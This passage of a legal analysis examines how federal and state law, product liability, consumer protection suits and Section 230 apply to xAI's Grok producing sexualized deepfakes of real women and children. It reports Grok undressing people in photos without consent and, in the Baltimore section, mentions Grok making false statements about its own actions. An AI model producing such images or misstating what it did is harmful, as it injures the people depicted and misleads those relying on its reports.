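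If an employee learns that @Grok has posted a forgery and leaves it online, prosecutors could argue that xAI is still publishing it. They could draw an analogy to the Ninth Circuit's view that a person distributes CSAM by knowingly leaving it in a shared folder. But the other half of the Act, where the penalties are civil, covers platforms that leave pictures up. That is a reason to think "publish" means the act of posting.

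The user who made the request may be easier to convict than xAI, because anyone who tags @Grok in a public thread knows that the reply will be public. Prosecutors would still need a court to accept that a user can be guilty of causing a company's software to publish an image. They could not charge an attempt, because neither the Act nor any general federal law makes attempting this offense a crime.

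### Pictures that stay in the app

xAI probably does not publish a picture when Grok delivers it privately to the user who asked for it. But the Act does not define "publish", and in defamation law, showing a statement to one other person counts as publishing it. Prosecutors could therefore argue that xAI publishes a forgery whenever it sends one to a user.

The 2022 law supports the opposite reading, that giving a picture to one user is more like transferring it than publishing it. Congress defined "disclose" in that law as to "transfer, publish, distribute, or make accessible", which suggests that publishing is narrower than transferring. The TAKE IT DOWN Act uses that law's definition of an intimate image but bans only publishing.

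On that reading, the crime begins only when the user posts the picture. A Grok Imagine link that anyone can open is closer to publication than a private chat is, although the user who shared the link would be a more obvious defendant than xAI.

### The defense for access providers

Congress added the new offenses to section 223 of the Communications Act, a much older law on obscene and harassing communications, and extended one of that section's defenses to them. Under that defense, nobody can be held to have committed a covered offense "solely for providing access or connection" to a network they do not control. The defense includes transmission, temporary storage and "access software", but only if these do not involve creating the content.

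xAI would have trouble using it. Grok creates the picture, and it does so on a system that xAI controls. The definition of access software also excludes tools that "create or provide the content". Even if xAI could get past all that, the defense is not available to anyone who knowingly advertises illegal communications or who provides access to an offending network that they own.

X could not easily use the defense either, because X runs its own network. The defense better fits an internet provider whose customer opens X. Even without the defense, prosecutors would still have to prove that xAI or X knowingly published the forgery.

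Another defense in the same part of the law could help both companies more. Under section 223, an employer is liable for what an employee or agent does only if the person acted within the scope of the job and the employer either knowingly authorized or approved the conduct or recklessly disregarded it. The new offenses are part of section 223, so this rule appears to cover them.

That is harder to prove than what the usual rule for corporate crime requires. If an xAI employee knowingly published a forgery, prosecutors would also have to show that the company approved of that conduct or recklessly ignored it. The warnings xAI received in August 2025 could help them show recklessness. They would still need to identify the employee, because a court is unlikely to treat Grok itself as an employee or agent.

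### The 48-hour removal duty

X's position is much simpler under the Act's removal requirement, because a platform must remove a reported picture whether or not it did anything wrong by hosting it.

A covered platform is a website, app or online service that is open to the public and either primarily provides a forum for user-generated content or publishes, curates, hosts or makes available non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of its business. The definition excludes email, broadband providers and most services that mainly offer content they have selected themselves.

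X clearly meets the first test. The duty also covers pictures that @Grok posted there, because it applies to any intimate image on the platform, regardless of who posted it.

The person in the picture, or someone authorized to act for her, starts the process with a written request. A valid one contains:

- a physical or electronic signature;
- enough information for the platform to find the picture;
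- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the picture is not consensual, with any relevant information;
- contact details.

She does not need a lawyer or a police report. The platform must explain the process in plain language, somewhere easy to find.

Once X receives a valid request, it must remove the picture as soon as possible and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies".

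The Act requires X to look only for identical copies of a reported image. If the six altered versions of the Ohio plaintiff's photo had been intimate images, a request about one would not have required X to look for the other five. The Act also does not require X or xAI to stop Grok from making a seventh. The rule works better for leaked photographs, which people copy, than for AI pictures, because a model can make a new version for anyone who asks.

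The exclusion for CSAM applies only to the Act's criminal provisions, so the parents of a girl in a morphed image can also use the removal process.

### Whether the duty covers the Grok app

The standalone Grok app is less clearly a covered platform. It is open to the public, but people mostly use it to talk to a model in private, which is hard to call a forum.

The other test is more promising. On May 20, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the removal duty, sent warning letters about "nudify" services (FTC, 2026). The agency alleged that 12 websites were breaking the law by giving people no way to request removal, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). The FTC evidently thinks that a service can be covered even if it mainly makes fake pictures rather than displaying them.

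A nudify site exists to make these pictures, whereas Grok does many other things, and xAI's terms forbid users to undress real people. xAI would say that any such pictures are misuse and not part of its business. But a company can do something regularly even if that is not its main business. The Reuters tests would help the FTC, although a sexualized picture is not necessarily an intimate one. The agency's argument is plausible, but no court is known to have ruled on it.

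Winning that argument might have little effect, because the duty applies only to pictures "published on" the platform. It would not cover pictures that users keep in private chats, so it would matter mostly for Grok Imagine links that people share.

The app in the Tennessee case could be covered if it was a nudify service that made its pictures available to others. The app's owner would then have the removal duty. xAI would not become a covered platform merely by supplying the model.

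### What the FTC has done

The Act treats a platform's failure to "reasonably comply" as a violation of an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC can seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (the 2025 maximum), and each day of a continuing failure can count as a separate violation. One picture left up for ten days past the deadline could therefore cost X about $530,000. The Act does not give the person in the picture a right to sue over the delay.

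Consumer groups wanted the FTC to act before the removal duty began. On January 5, 2026, Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Renews Urgent Call to FTC, FCC, DOJ and State AGs* (2026) asked federal and state agencies to act against xAI, repeating a request fifteen groups had made about Grok Imagine in August 2025. In March, FTC Commissioner Mark Meador called the removal duty a top priority, though he hoped the agency would never have to enforce it. CyberScoop thought xAI could become one of the FTC's first major confrontations with the technology industry.

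Shortly before the deadline, the FTC sent reminders to X and other large companies, including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok (ABA Journal, *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*). When enforcement began on May 19, the FTC (2026) opened a website, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or have no process for making them. In September, it was still asking people to report such platforms (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

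It is not clear whether the FTC has opened an inquiry into X or xAI under the Act. The agency normally keeps its investigations confidential, and it did not publicly name the recipients of the May 20 letters.

X has introduced reporting tools for the 48-hour process. It also said it had invested in automation and outside partners to deal with known intimate images before anyone reports them, according to The Dallas Express' *Take It Down Act Enforced*. Matching known images works for copies of a file that someone has already reported, but it is much less useful against a picture Grok has just made.

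### The first criminal cases

Strahler pleaded guilty in April 2026 to cyberstalking, producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries. He had harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nudes, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He sent one woman's co-workers fake videos of her having sex with her father, and demanded nude photos from the victims' mothers. He had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and used over 100 web-based models.

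He received 15 years in prison, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. That prison term is weak evidence of the Act's effect, because the Act allows at most two years for publishing a forgery of an adult, while the obscenity offense alone carries five to twenty. He began harassing the women in December 2024 and police arrested him in June 2025, so most of the harassment also predated the Act.

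Two cases in Brooklyn may test the Act more directly. According to the Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, prosecutors charged Cornelius Shannon and Arturo Hernandez in May 2026 with posting thousands of fake sexual pictures and videos of celebrities, elected officials and people they knew. Beck reports that one man's page had at least 2.1 million visits. The other allegedly published about 113 albums showing at least 50 women, including one made from high school yearbook pictures. These are allegations. If either man goes to trial, a court may have to decide how realistic a fake must look and when a fake of a politician is a matter of public concern.

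Prosecutors have used the Act against websites as well as individual posters. In June the government seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had hosted hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes, according to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. But those sites were devoted to fake pornography, and seizing X's domain over a small share of its posts would raise far greater First Amendment problems.

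All three defendants are accused of posting or sending the pictures themselves, or have admitted it. So none of these cases tests how the Act applies when a company's account posts a picture at a user's request.

### Mistaken notices and selective enforcement

Gizmodo's *FTC's Strict Anti-Deepfake Rule Kicks in Today* reports that critics expect the removal duty to be a disaster for free speech. The way Congress wrote the law gives them good reason for concern. Platforms risk a penalty if they leave up an intimate image, but the law protects them from liability if they remove a lawful picture in good faith. A cautious company with 48 hours to decide will often remove whatever someone complains about.

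The process also has weaker protections against false complaints than the one for copyright. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the person who complains must swear that they have the authority to do so, can be liable for knowingly false claims, and may face a counter-notice from the user who posted the material. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no equivalent rules. A politician could claim that an embarrassing but ordinary photo is an intimate image, and the user who posted it would have no right under the Act to object.

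Supporters can answer that a request must be signed and must identify a particular picture, which discourages some abuse. The duty also covers only intimate images, so X can lawfully refuse to remove a cartoon, a news photo or a bikini picture. The Act protects a platform from liability for a mistaken removal only if the facts made unlawful publication "apparent". These limits help most when a platform is willing to check each request and refuse invalid ones. X may be more willing than most, given Musk's views on moderation. Smaller companies have less reason to risk refusing a request.

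The lack of a counter-notice is easier to defend. If a user could have a nude picture restored by disputing the complaint, the victim would have to keep seeking its removal while strangers could see it. Congress could penalize knowingly false requests without creating that problem or slowing down honest requests.

The other main objection is that the government will choose its targets for political reasons. Victims cannot enforce the removal duty themselves, so they have no way to make X comply with it if the FTC doesn't act. Samir Jain doubted that the Trump administration would act against Musk, and the record so far does little to settle the question. The FTC reminded X and other companies of their obligations, but the known targets since then have been nudify sites, fake pornography sites and individual men. This could reflect favoritism, but agencies also tend to start with the easiest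 cases.

The government generally has five years to bring a federal criminal charge or seek a civil penalty, so a later administration could still prosecute someone until January 2031 for a forgery published in January 2026. It could also seek penalties for removal requests that X ignores now, if victims have kept copies of their requests and records of when they sent them.

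## State deepfake, product liability and consumer protection law

The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives the person in a picture no right to sue, so most of the people and officials who have sued xAI rely at least partly on state law. They use intimate-image statutes, which concern the picture itself; product liability law, which concerns how xAI designed Grok; and consumer protection law, which concerns what the companies told the public. Section 230 may block some of these claims, and each kind of law has its own limits.

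### How state intimate-image laws differ

Every state has a law against sharing real intimate images without consent. South Carolina was the last to pass one, in 2025. More than 40 states also cover fabricated images, although the count depends on how clearly a law has to mention them to be included.

Most of these laws apply only when someone shares a picture. Texas also makes it a crime to knowingly produce a sexual deepfake of someone without consent, even if nobody else sees it.

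States also differ on the required state of mind. Some require an intent to harass or harm the person pictured. Prosecutors can often prove this intent in a case against a vengeful ex-boyfriend, but would struggle to prove it against a company whose software responds to strangers automatically. Other states require only that the defendant should have known that the person did not consent.

Few of the laws mention companies that supply the software. Minnesota's ban on nudification tools does, and in September xAI failed to get a court to block it, according to *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* (Klasfeld, 2026).

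### California's civil statute

California has one of the broadest laws, section 1708.86 of its Civil Code. It dates from 2020, and an amendment took effect on January 1, 2026, the day after Musk posted his bikini picture. The person pictured can now sue anyone who:

- creates a fabricated sexual image and intentionally discloses it, if they knew or reasonably should have known that the person did not consent or was a minor;
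- intentionally discloses an image that someone else created, knowing that the person did not consent to its creation;
- knowingly facilitates, or recklessly aids or abets, either of these.

@Grok's public posts fit the first item best. "Reasonably should have known" is much easier to prove than the knowledge federal law requires. When a stranger replies to a woman's photo with a request to undress her, it is easy to guess that she hasn't agreed. xAI could answer that it did not "intentionally" disclose a picture that no employee had seen. A court would then have to decide whether it is enough that xAI intended the account to post whatever Grok generated.

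The third item is new and could make xAI liable even if a court decided that the user was the real creator. Recklessness usually means going ahead despite a known risk, and xAI had received many warnings by early January. Recklessness is a lower standard than federal aiding and abetting, which requires intent.

The amendment also covers companies that help keep a "deepfake pornography service" running, such as a web host or payment processor. If a company receives evidence that the service is breaking the law and keeps supplying it for more than 30 days, the law presumes that the company is liable too. A service counts only if its primary purpose is making sexual deepfakes, which isn't true of Grok. It might be true of the unnamed app in the Tennessee case, and a company that licensed an image model to such an app would closely resemble these suppliers. But the man in that case made his pictures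 in 2025, before the amendment took effect.

A plaintiff can recover the defendant's profits, plus either her own losses or a fixed award of $1,500 to $50,000. The maximum rises to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. Since January, public prosecutors can also sue, for up to $25,000 per violation or $50,000 for a malicious one.

The law still leaves out much of what Grok made. The image must show nudity or sexual conduct, so an ordinary bikini picture does not count. "Disclose" means making the image available to the public, so the law probably does not cover a picture that stays in a user's private chat. The statute is clearer than the TAKE IT DOWN Act that a disclaimer is no defense, so xAI could not escape liability by arguing that everyone in the thread knew the picture was fake.

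### New York and Virginia

New York has two civil laws that could apply. Under section 52-c of its Civil Rights Law, the person in a sexual deepfake can sue anyone who published it and knew or should have known that she did not consent. This resembles the first item in California's law, but New York has no equivalent of the new rule for companies that recklessly help. Section 52-c also sets no fixed award, so the plaintiff has to prove what her injury is worth. A defendant could argue that the section's term "audio visual work" covers video but not still pictures.

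The other New York law, section 52-b, plainly covers still pictures. But the plaintiff has to show that an individual published the image in order to harass, annoy or alarm her, so the law is less suited to suing xAI than to suing a user. Someone pictured on X may get more use from the part that lets her ask a court to order a website to remove the image permanently.

Virginia extended its intimate-image law to fabricated pictures in 2019, earlier than most states. The law covers exposed buttocks and breasts, so it might apply to a picture of someone in a very small bikini that federal law would not cover. However, it is a criminal law, and it applies only to someone who maliciously shares or sells the picture with intent to coerce, harass or intimidate. It also exempts online providers from responsibility for content that another person provides. If prosecuted, xAI could invoke both the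 intent requirement and the exemption, and it would probably win on intent. When Virginia's attorney general sued over Grok in November, he used a consumer protection law instead.

### California's investigation and the attorneys general's letter

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in mid-January. On January 16 he sent xAI a cease and desist letter demanding that it immediately stop the creation and distribution of non-consensual intimate images and CSAM (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). CalMatters (2026) reported that he cited the amended deepfake law and public decency laws. He also gave xAI some credit for blocking bikini pictures where they are illegal.

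A cease and desist letter is not a court order, so xAI could not be punished merely for ignoring it. California is not known to have sued xAI or obtained an order against it. According to Baldocchi, the Associated Press found that a free X account in California could still produce non-consensual images after xAI announced its restrictions. Whether those images were illegal there would depend on how much they showed.

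On January 23, a week after Bonta's letter, a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general sent xAI a joint letter. They represented 31 states, three territories and the District of Columbia. Connecticut, North Carolina, Utah and Pennsylvania led the group, according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. The signatories listed in the Maryland Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI* do not include California, which was already acting on its own, or Texas, where X has its headquarters.

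The attorneys general acknowledged that other AI tools have similar problems and that users share the blame. They thought Grok deserved special attention because it made these images so easy to produce and publish. They asked xAI to explain how it would:

- make Grok incapable of producing non-consensual intimate images or CSAM;
- eliminate the ones it had already produced;
- take action against the users responsible;
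- let X users decide whether Grok can edit what they post.

The last demand is probably the most useful. If a woman could switch off edits to her photos, she would be protected without anyone having to judge whether a picture showed enough to be illegal. But this would not help someone whose photo a stranger uploads to Grok's app.

The North Carolina Department of Justice accepted that xAI's recent measures seemed to have reduced the number of sexualized images, but wanted proof that they worked. The letter has no legal force, but it could matter in court because after January 23 xAI can hardly claim it was unaware of the complaint. Arizona's attorney general also opened an investigation in January.

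### Grok as a defective product

Ashley St. Clair and the plaintiffs in both California class actions argue that Grok is a defectively designed product. This theory could help people the intimate-image laws don't cover, because it does not depend on whether the picture shows nudity. California and New York also let bystanders sue over defective products, so the plaintiff does not have to be a Grok user.

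California courts have two tests for a design defect, from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in a foreseeable way. It is also defective if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits were greater. xAI would therefore have to prove that the benefits of letting users digitally undress strangers in photographs outweighed the risks.

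New York also weighs risk against usefulness. Baldocchi cites *Hoover v. New Holland* (2014), in which the state's highest court defined a defective product as one that is unreasonably dangerous for its intended use and not useful enough to justify the danger. The plaintiff must also show that the design was a substantial cause of her injury. A judge in Texas, where St. Clair's case is going, may instead apply Texas law, which would require St. Clair to prove that a safer alternative design existed.

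The plaintiffs should not have much trouble identifying a safer design. Rankin reports that Virginia, in its complaint, describes most major AI developers as having built products that people can't use to make sexualized images. xAI's restrictions in January are even better evidence that it could have done more, but the plaintiffs may not be able to use them freely. Federal courts exclude evidence of later safety improvements when a plaintiff offers it to prove a defect, so that companies aren't afraid to fix their products. The plaintiffs could use the January restrictions if xAI argued that a safer design was impossible.

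A claim for failure to warn is weaker. A manufacturer must warn about dangers that it knows or could know of and that ordinary people would not recognize. But warning the person typing the request would achieve little, because that person wants the picture. The South Carolina woman in the San José case could argue that she would not have posted her photo if xAI had warned X users that anyone might alter their photos. The Tennessee girls have no similar argument, because a warning on X or Grok would not have stopped their school from printing their photos in a yearbook.

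### Whether Grok and its pictures are products

Product liability developed around physical things such as cars and machines, and courts have been reluctant to extend it to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit held that the information in a book is not a product. The court suggested in passing that software might be a product.

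In more recent decisions, judges have looked at which part of the software caused the harm. In 2023, a federal judge in northern California considered social media features one by one and treated some, including parental controls and age checks, as products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims over a chatbot her son had used before his suicide, but only to the extent that the claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

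On that approach, the answer depends on how the plaintiffs describe the defect. If they say a picture is harmful because of what it shows, xAI can compare it to the mushroom book. They would do better to focus on missing filters or on Grok's inability to delete its own posts. Those are features of a system, and xAI could change them without expressing a different idea. The distinction is not perfect, because filters are meant to stop certain pictures.

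The type of injury is another difficulty, because product liability mainly covers physical injury and property damage. Courts are more cautious about awarding damages for distress or a damaged reputation alone, which are the injuries most of Grok's victims suffered. The plaintiff in *Garcia*, by contrast, was suing over a death. The negligence and privacy claims in the Grok cases could matter more if a judge applies these traditional limits.

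When another company's app uses xAI's model, xAI may also argue that it supplied only a component. A component maker is generally liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker played a substantial part in designing the finished product. The defense therefore depends partly on whether the missing safeguards belonged in xAI's model or in the app.

### Baltimore's lawsuit

Baltimore sued X Corp., two xAI companies and SpaceX in the city's circuit court on March 24, 2026 (City of Baltimore, *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp*, 2026). The city's lawyers said Baltimore was the largest city to sue xAI over deepfakes, according to Insurance Journal's *Baltimore Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual ‘Deepfakes’* (2026).

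Baltimore relies on its Consumer Protection Ordinance, which takes its definition of unfair and deceptive practices from Maryland law. Under that definition, a statement is deceptive if it has the capacity or tendency to mislead consumers. The city does not have to identify anyone who was misled or lost money. It can also sue over a failure to disclose an important fact.

Its main argument is that the companies told the public they banned the kinds of pictures Grok was making. X's rules promised "zero tolerance" of child sexual exploitation and allowed adult nudity only if everyone involved had consented. xAI's acceptable use policy banned pornographic pictures of real people. In January 2024, Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, told the Senate that X prohibited putting a person's face on someone else's nude body.

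The published policies are good evidence because both companies presented them to users and kept them in place during the surge. Yaccarino's testimony is weaker, since she was speaking to senators nearly two years before the surge and what she said may have been true at the time.

Baltimore may not be able to attribute one of its most damaging quotations to the companies. The complaint says their marketing stated that Spicy mode "does not support uploading photos of real people", but the quotation comes from a Grok-themed website at an address that xAI and X do not normally use. Baltimore will have to show that one of the companies ran or approved the site. The city also treats @Grok's post about "lapses in safeguards" as an admission, although Grok has generated false statements about its own actions.

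Baltimore also claims that the companies acted unfairly, which does not require a false statement. The city argues that people could not reasonably avoid the harm because Grok could alter their photos without notifying them. This is probably the better claim for someone who never read X's rules, and it more directly addresses what was wrong with Grok.

The city wants the maximum penalty for each violation and an order making the companies change Grok's design and marketing. The complaint also mentions restitution and disgorgement (giving up profits from the practice). The city estimates that at least 175,000 residents had X accounts, a number it scaled down from a national figure. It says they were all directly exposed to Grok's pictures or to the risk of having their own photos altered. They may have been at risk, but having an account does not mean that someone saw these pictures.

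Ben Yelin of the University of Maryland told Technical.ly that cities often do better suing under state consumer law than under local law alone. Baltimore's use of the state definition may therefore help its suit. The case moved to federal court in May (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Baltimore City's Suit Against Musk Heads To Federal Court*). No ruling on whether the companies broke the ordinance has been reported.

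### The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits

Virginia and Oregon filed separate but coordinated lawsuits over Grok's sexual images on November 23, 2026. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk’s SpaceX over Grok’s sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these were the first such lawsuits by US states. Both states hired the law firm of Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and named SpaceX, X and SpaceX's AI subsidiary as defendants.

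The states' theory is close to Baltimore's. They say the companies left out or removed standard safeguards to make Grok more attractive, then assured people that it was safe. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, says in his office's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* that X users believed false assurances about the safety of their data and images. In *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), the Oregon Department of Justice also accuses the companies of promoting both X and Grok as safe.

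Virginia also alleges that X made false or misleading statements in January, after the scandal began, about its new limits on edits of real people. According to the state, users could still put people in revealing clothes in Grok's app and on its website. It also says that limiting image generation to paying users "simply made that generation profitable", Rankin reports.

Oregon adds that the companies did not disclose risks they knew about. According to Silverman, the state's complaint says xAI has sent NCMEC more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation since 2025, and that investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 of them. The number of reports suggests that xAI knew it had a serious problem, but it does not show how often Grok itself was making CSAM.

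Oregon also calls the companies' conduct "unconscionable". This claim looks harder to make, because the examples in Oregon's law involve taking advantage of a customer during a sale, such as a customer who is ignorant or ill, and most of the people Grok undressed were not buying anything from xAI.

Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each willful violation and will have to prove the number of violations at trial. Oregon law allows up to $25,000 per willful violation, and the state says its claim exceeds $1 million but has not named a total. Both states also want court orders requiring the companies to give up their profits and forbidding further violations. Oregon has asked for a jury.

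The total penalty will depend heavily on what counts as one violation. If each false statement counts once, the penalties would hardly matter to SpaceX. If a court instead counted each user who received a false statement, the penalties for a million Virginians would total $2.5 billion. Courts have some discretion over penalties, and a figure that large would be hard to defend for a policy that most users probably never read.

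### Why a state might choose a deception claim

A deception claim avoids most of the problems of suing under a deepfake law. Virginia does not have to prove that xAI meant to harass anyone, that it knew about a particular picture, or that the picture meets a legal definition of nudity. If X promised that @Grok would not put real people in bikinis and @Grok kept doing so, the promise was false, even if each picture was lawful. Attorneys general also have clear authority to enforce consumer law, whereas often only the person pictured can sue under a deepfake law.

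An earlier ruling gives Virginia another reason to expect some success. A Richmond court let the state sue TikTok under the same consumer law, according to the Virginia Attorney General's Office. The court ruled that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred the claims. The ruling does not bind other judges, but Virginia also filed its Grok suit in Richmond. TikTok is free to use, so the ruling also helps Virginia if xAI argues that people who pay nothing are not consumers.

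California had less reason to take this route. Its deepfake law lets the attorney general, Rob Bonta, seek penalties and covers some companies that recklessly help users, so Bonta could threaten xAI with it directly. He would still need a consumer or public decency law for most of the bikini pictures.

### What the states must prove

The states have to identify what the companies said and show that it was false or misleading. xAI's best argument is that a rule such as "You may not post intimate images without consent" tells users how to behave and does not guarantee that nobody will break it. Every large platform has rules that people break. The states can answer that this rule was different because the company's own software produced the prohibited images, under the company's own name.

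X's January announcement is easier to test because it specifically described what X had done, rather than how users should behave. But it was about the @Grok account, and the New York Times found that the account did mostly stop answering requests for bikini images. Virginia may therefore have to argue that a true statement about one way of using Grok misled people about the others. Consumer law allows that argument, but it is harder to win than one about a plainly false statement.

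The states' two main arguments are also in tension. They say xAI openly marketed Grok as less restricted than its competitors, but also that it misled people into thinking Grok was safe. Virginia itself quotes xAI's early promise that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that other systems reject, so a jury may question whether anyone was deceived. The states will probably answer that people could expect adult jokes and invented nudes from Grok without expecting it to undress photos of their daughters, especially when xAI's policy banned that.

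 That answer works only for people who had some idea of the policy, and the unfairness claims fit everyone else better.

To obtain the penalties, the states must also show that the violations were willful. Oregon need only show that the companies should have known they were breaking the law. Virginia can point to anything the companies kept doing after the attorney general formally notified them that it was illegal. Stanciuc reports that SpaceX told investors in October that Virginia was considering a lawsuit, so it knew about the state's objections by then.

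In its reply to the lawsuits, the company again blamed its users and said its protections are designed to refuse any request for explicit images of minors or real people. That reply is a better defense against a claim that Grok was unsafe than against a claim that the companies misled people about it. It is also a new public statement about safety, so the states could use it against the company if their experts find that Grok still makes such images. The statement refers only to "explicit" images, so it may not cover bikini pictures.

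Virginia and Oregon may find it easier than Baltimore to stay out of federal court. A company can often move a case to federal court when the two sides are citizens of different states. A city counts as a citizen of its state for this purpose, but a state is not a citizen of any state, so the companies would need another ground to move a case brought by Virginia or Oregon, such as a question of federal law.

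Even if the states win, the people in the pictures may get little compensation. Civil penalties normally go to the government, and restitution generally goes to consumers who lost money. A woman whose photo Grok altered may have lost no money, and a girl who never used X or Grok was not the companies' customer. An order requiring xAI to change how Grok works could protect both in future, but they would probably still have to bring their own cases to get compensation.

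## Whether Section 230 protects a company from claims over its own model's output

Section 230 could defeat most of the civil claims against xAI and X if a court decides that Grok's pictures came from someone else. Congress passed it in 1996, a year after a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service that moderated its message boards, could be liable for a user's post much as a newspaper is liable for what it prints. Congress wanted services to be able to remove offensive posts without becoming liable for the ones they missed.

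Under the main rule, in subsection (c)(1), courts may not treat the provider of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* gives the standard example: a person who defames someone on Facebook is responsible for the post, and Meta is not.

Section 230(c)(1) covers only information provided by "another information content provider". Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A Grok picture can therefore have two providers, and proof that a user helped to create it would not by itself protect xAI.

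To claim Section 230 protection, a company must show that it provides an interactive computer service, that the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that the information came from someone else. X clearly provides such a service. xAI probably does too, because many people use Grok at once over the internet. The main disputes are about the other two requirements.

### Exceptions for crimes and intellectual property

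Section 230 has no effect on the enforcement of federal criminal law. Subsection (e)(1) exempts the CSAM chapter, the obscenity chapter, section 223 of the Communications Act and every other federal criminal statute. Congress put the TAKE IT DOWN Act's crimes in section 223, so Section 230 would not prevent a federal prosecutor from charging xAI under that Act or under CSAM law.

The Act's 48-hour removal duty is civil, so this exception does not cover it. X could argue that penalizing it for leaving up a user's picture treats it as the publisher. But Congress wrote the duty in 2025 specifically for platforms that host other people's pictures, and courts usually let a later, more specific law prevail over an earlier, general one.

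States can enforce laws that are consistent with Section 230, but subsection (e)(3) forbids liability under any state law that is inconsistent with it, and there is no general exception for state crimes. If a state prosecutor charged X over pictures that users had posted, X could raise a Section 230 defense that would not be available against a federal prosecutor.

Section 230's exception for intellectual property could help people who sue over the use of their likeness. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), a television presenter sued over a dating advertisement that used her photo, and the Third Circuit held that a state right of publicity counts as intellectual property. But the Ninth Circuit held in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007) that the exception covers only federal intellectual property. Both California class actions are in the Ninth Circuit, so the exception does not help their right of publicity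 claims.

### Why the exception for crimes does not help victims who sue

Masha's Law lets victims sue over federal CSAM crimes, so a plaintiff can argue that her lawsuit helps "enforce" those criminal statutes and so falls within subsection (e)(1). Most courts have rejected this argument. The First Circuit rejected it in a 2016 case against the advertising site Backpage, and the Second Circuit did so in *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a suit by victims of terrorism.

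The subsection's heading is "No effect on criminal law", and a private suit for damages is not a criminal case, even when the plaintiff must prove that the defendant committed a crime. Congress seems to have read the subsection the same way, because in 2018 it added a separate exception for some civil trafficking claims, which would have been unnecessary if the exception for criminal law already covered civil suits. Congress has not added a similar exception for CSAM claims.

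Goldman reports that the judge in *Doe v. Apple* applied this rule to Masha's Law in 2025. The judge would have dismissed the claim on that ground even if the plaintiffs had proved that Apple knew about the videos.

Some plaintiffs have tried to avoid Section 230 by suing a platform for possessing CSAM rather than publishing it. The first judge in the Alabama case against Pornhub accepted this argument, reasoning that CSAM is contraband and not "information". In the large federal case in California over social media addiction, another judge disagreed, reasoning that a platform would have to screen what users upload to avoid possessing it, and that screening is part of a publisher's job.

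That second argument fits storage much better than Grok. The photographs users gave Grok were mostly lawful, so screening uploads for CSAM would have found nothing. xAI could have avoided possessing the illegal pictures by not generating them.

The Tennessee plaintiffs may therefore not need an exception to Section 230, because it does not protect xAI from their claims if xAI helped to create the pictures.

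### The test from *Roommates.com*

Courts usually apply a test from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a Ninth Circuit decision about a roommate-matching website, to decide who developed online content. The site made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether children would live with them, and had them choose their preferences from menus. Housing groups said this violated fair housing laws. The court held that the site had helped to develop the answers and had no protection for them. But it was protected for what users wrote in a blank comments box, even when their comments were discriminatory.

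Under the test, a website helps to develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Contributing to the content in some other way is not enough. A search engine that someone uses to look for a "white roommate" is a neutral tool, because it adds nothing to the discrimination.

The court also said that a website keeps its protection if it corrects the spelling in a user's post or shortens it. But if a user writes that a man "did not steal the artwork" and the website deletes the word "not", the website is responsible for the libel because it turned an innocent statement into a libelous one.

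Roommates.com eventually won because the Ninth Circuit held in 2012 that fair housing law did not cover a person's choice of roommate. A defendant that loses the protection of Section 230 may still have other defenses, and the plaintiff still has to prove its case.

### Applying the test to an edited photo

Suppose a user finds a photo of a clothed woman on X and asks Grok to show her nude. The picture comes about in four steps:

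1. The user selects the photo. This determines who appears in the picture and, in most cases, that she has not consented.
2. The user types the request, which determines what kind of picture it will be.
3. Grok generates a body, matches it to her face, pose and surroundings, and makes the result look real.
4. The system sends the picture to the user, or @Grok posts it.

An intimate image is unlawful when it shows a recognizable person nude or in a sexual act and she did not agree to it. A digital forgery must also look authentic. The user chooses the person and is usually responsible for the lack of consent, while Grok supplies the nudity and the realism. Under CSAM law, the user similarly chooses an identifiable child, and Grok generates the depiction of sexually explicit conduct.

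One way to test Grok's contribution is to remove it, which leaves an ordinary photo and a crude prompt, neither of which is an intimate image. If the user had instead pasted the woman's face onto a nude photo with editing software, the user would have supplied the nude body, and the software would have contributed only the means of combining it with her face.

Grok's edit therefore looks a lot like deleting the word "not" in the court's example, because the edit itself makes a lawful photo unlawful. The comparison is not exact, because Grok made the change at a user's request, whereas the website in the example acted on its own initiative.

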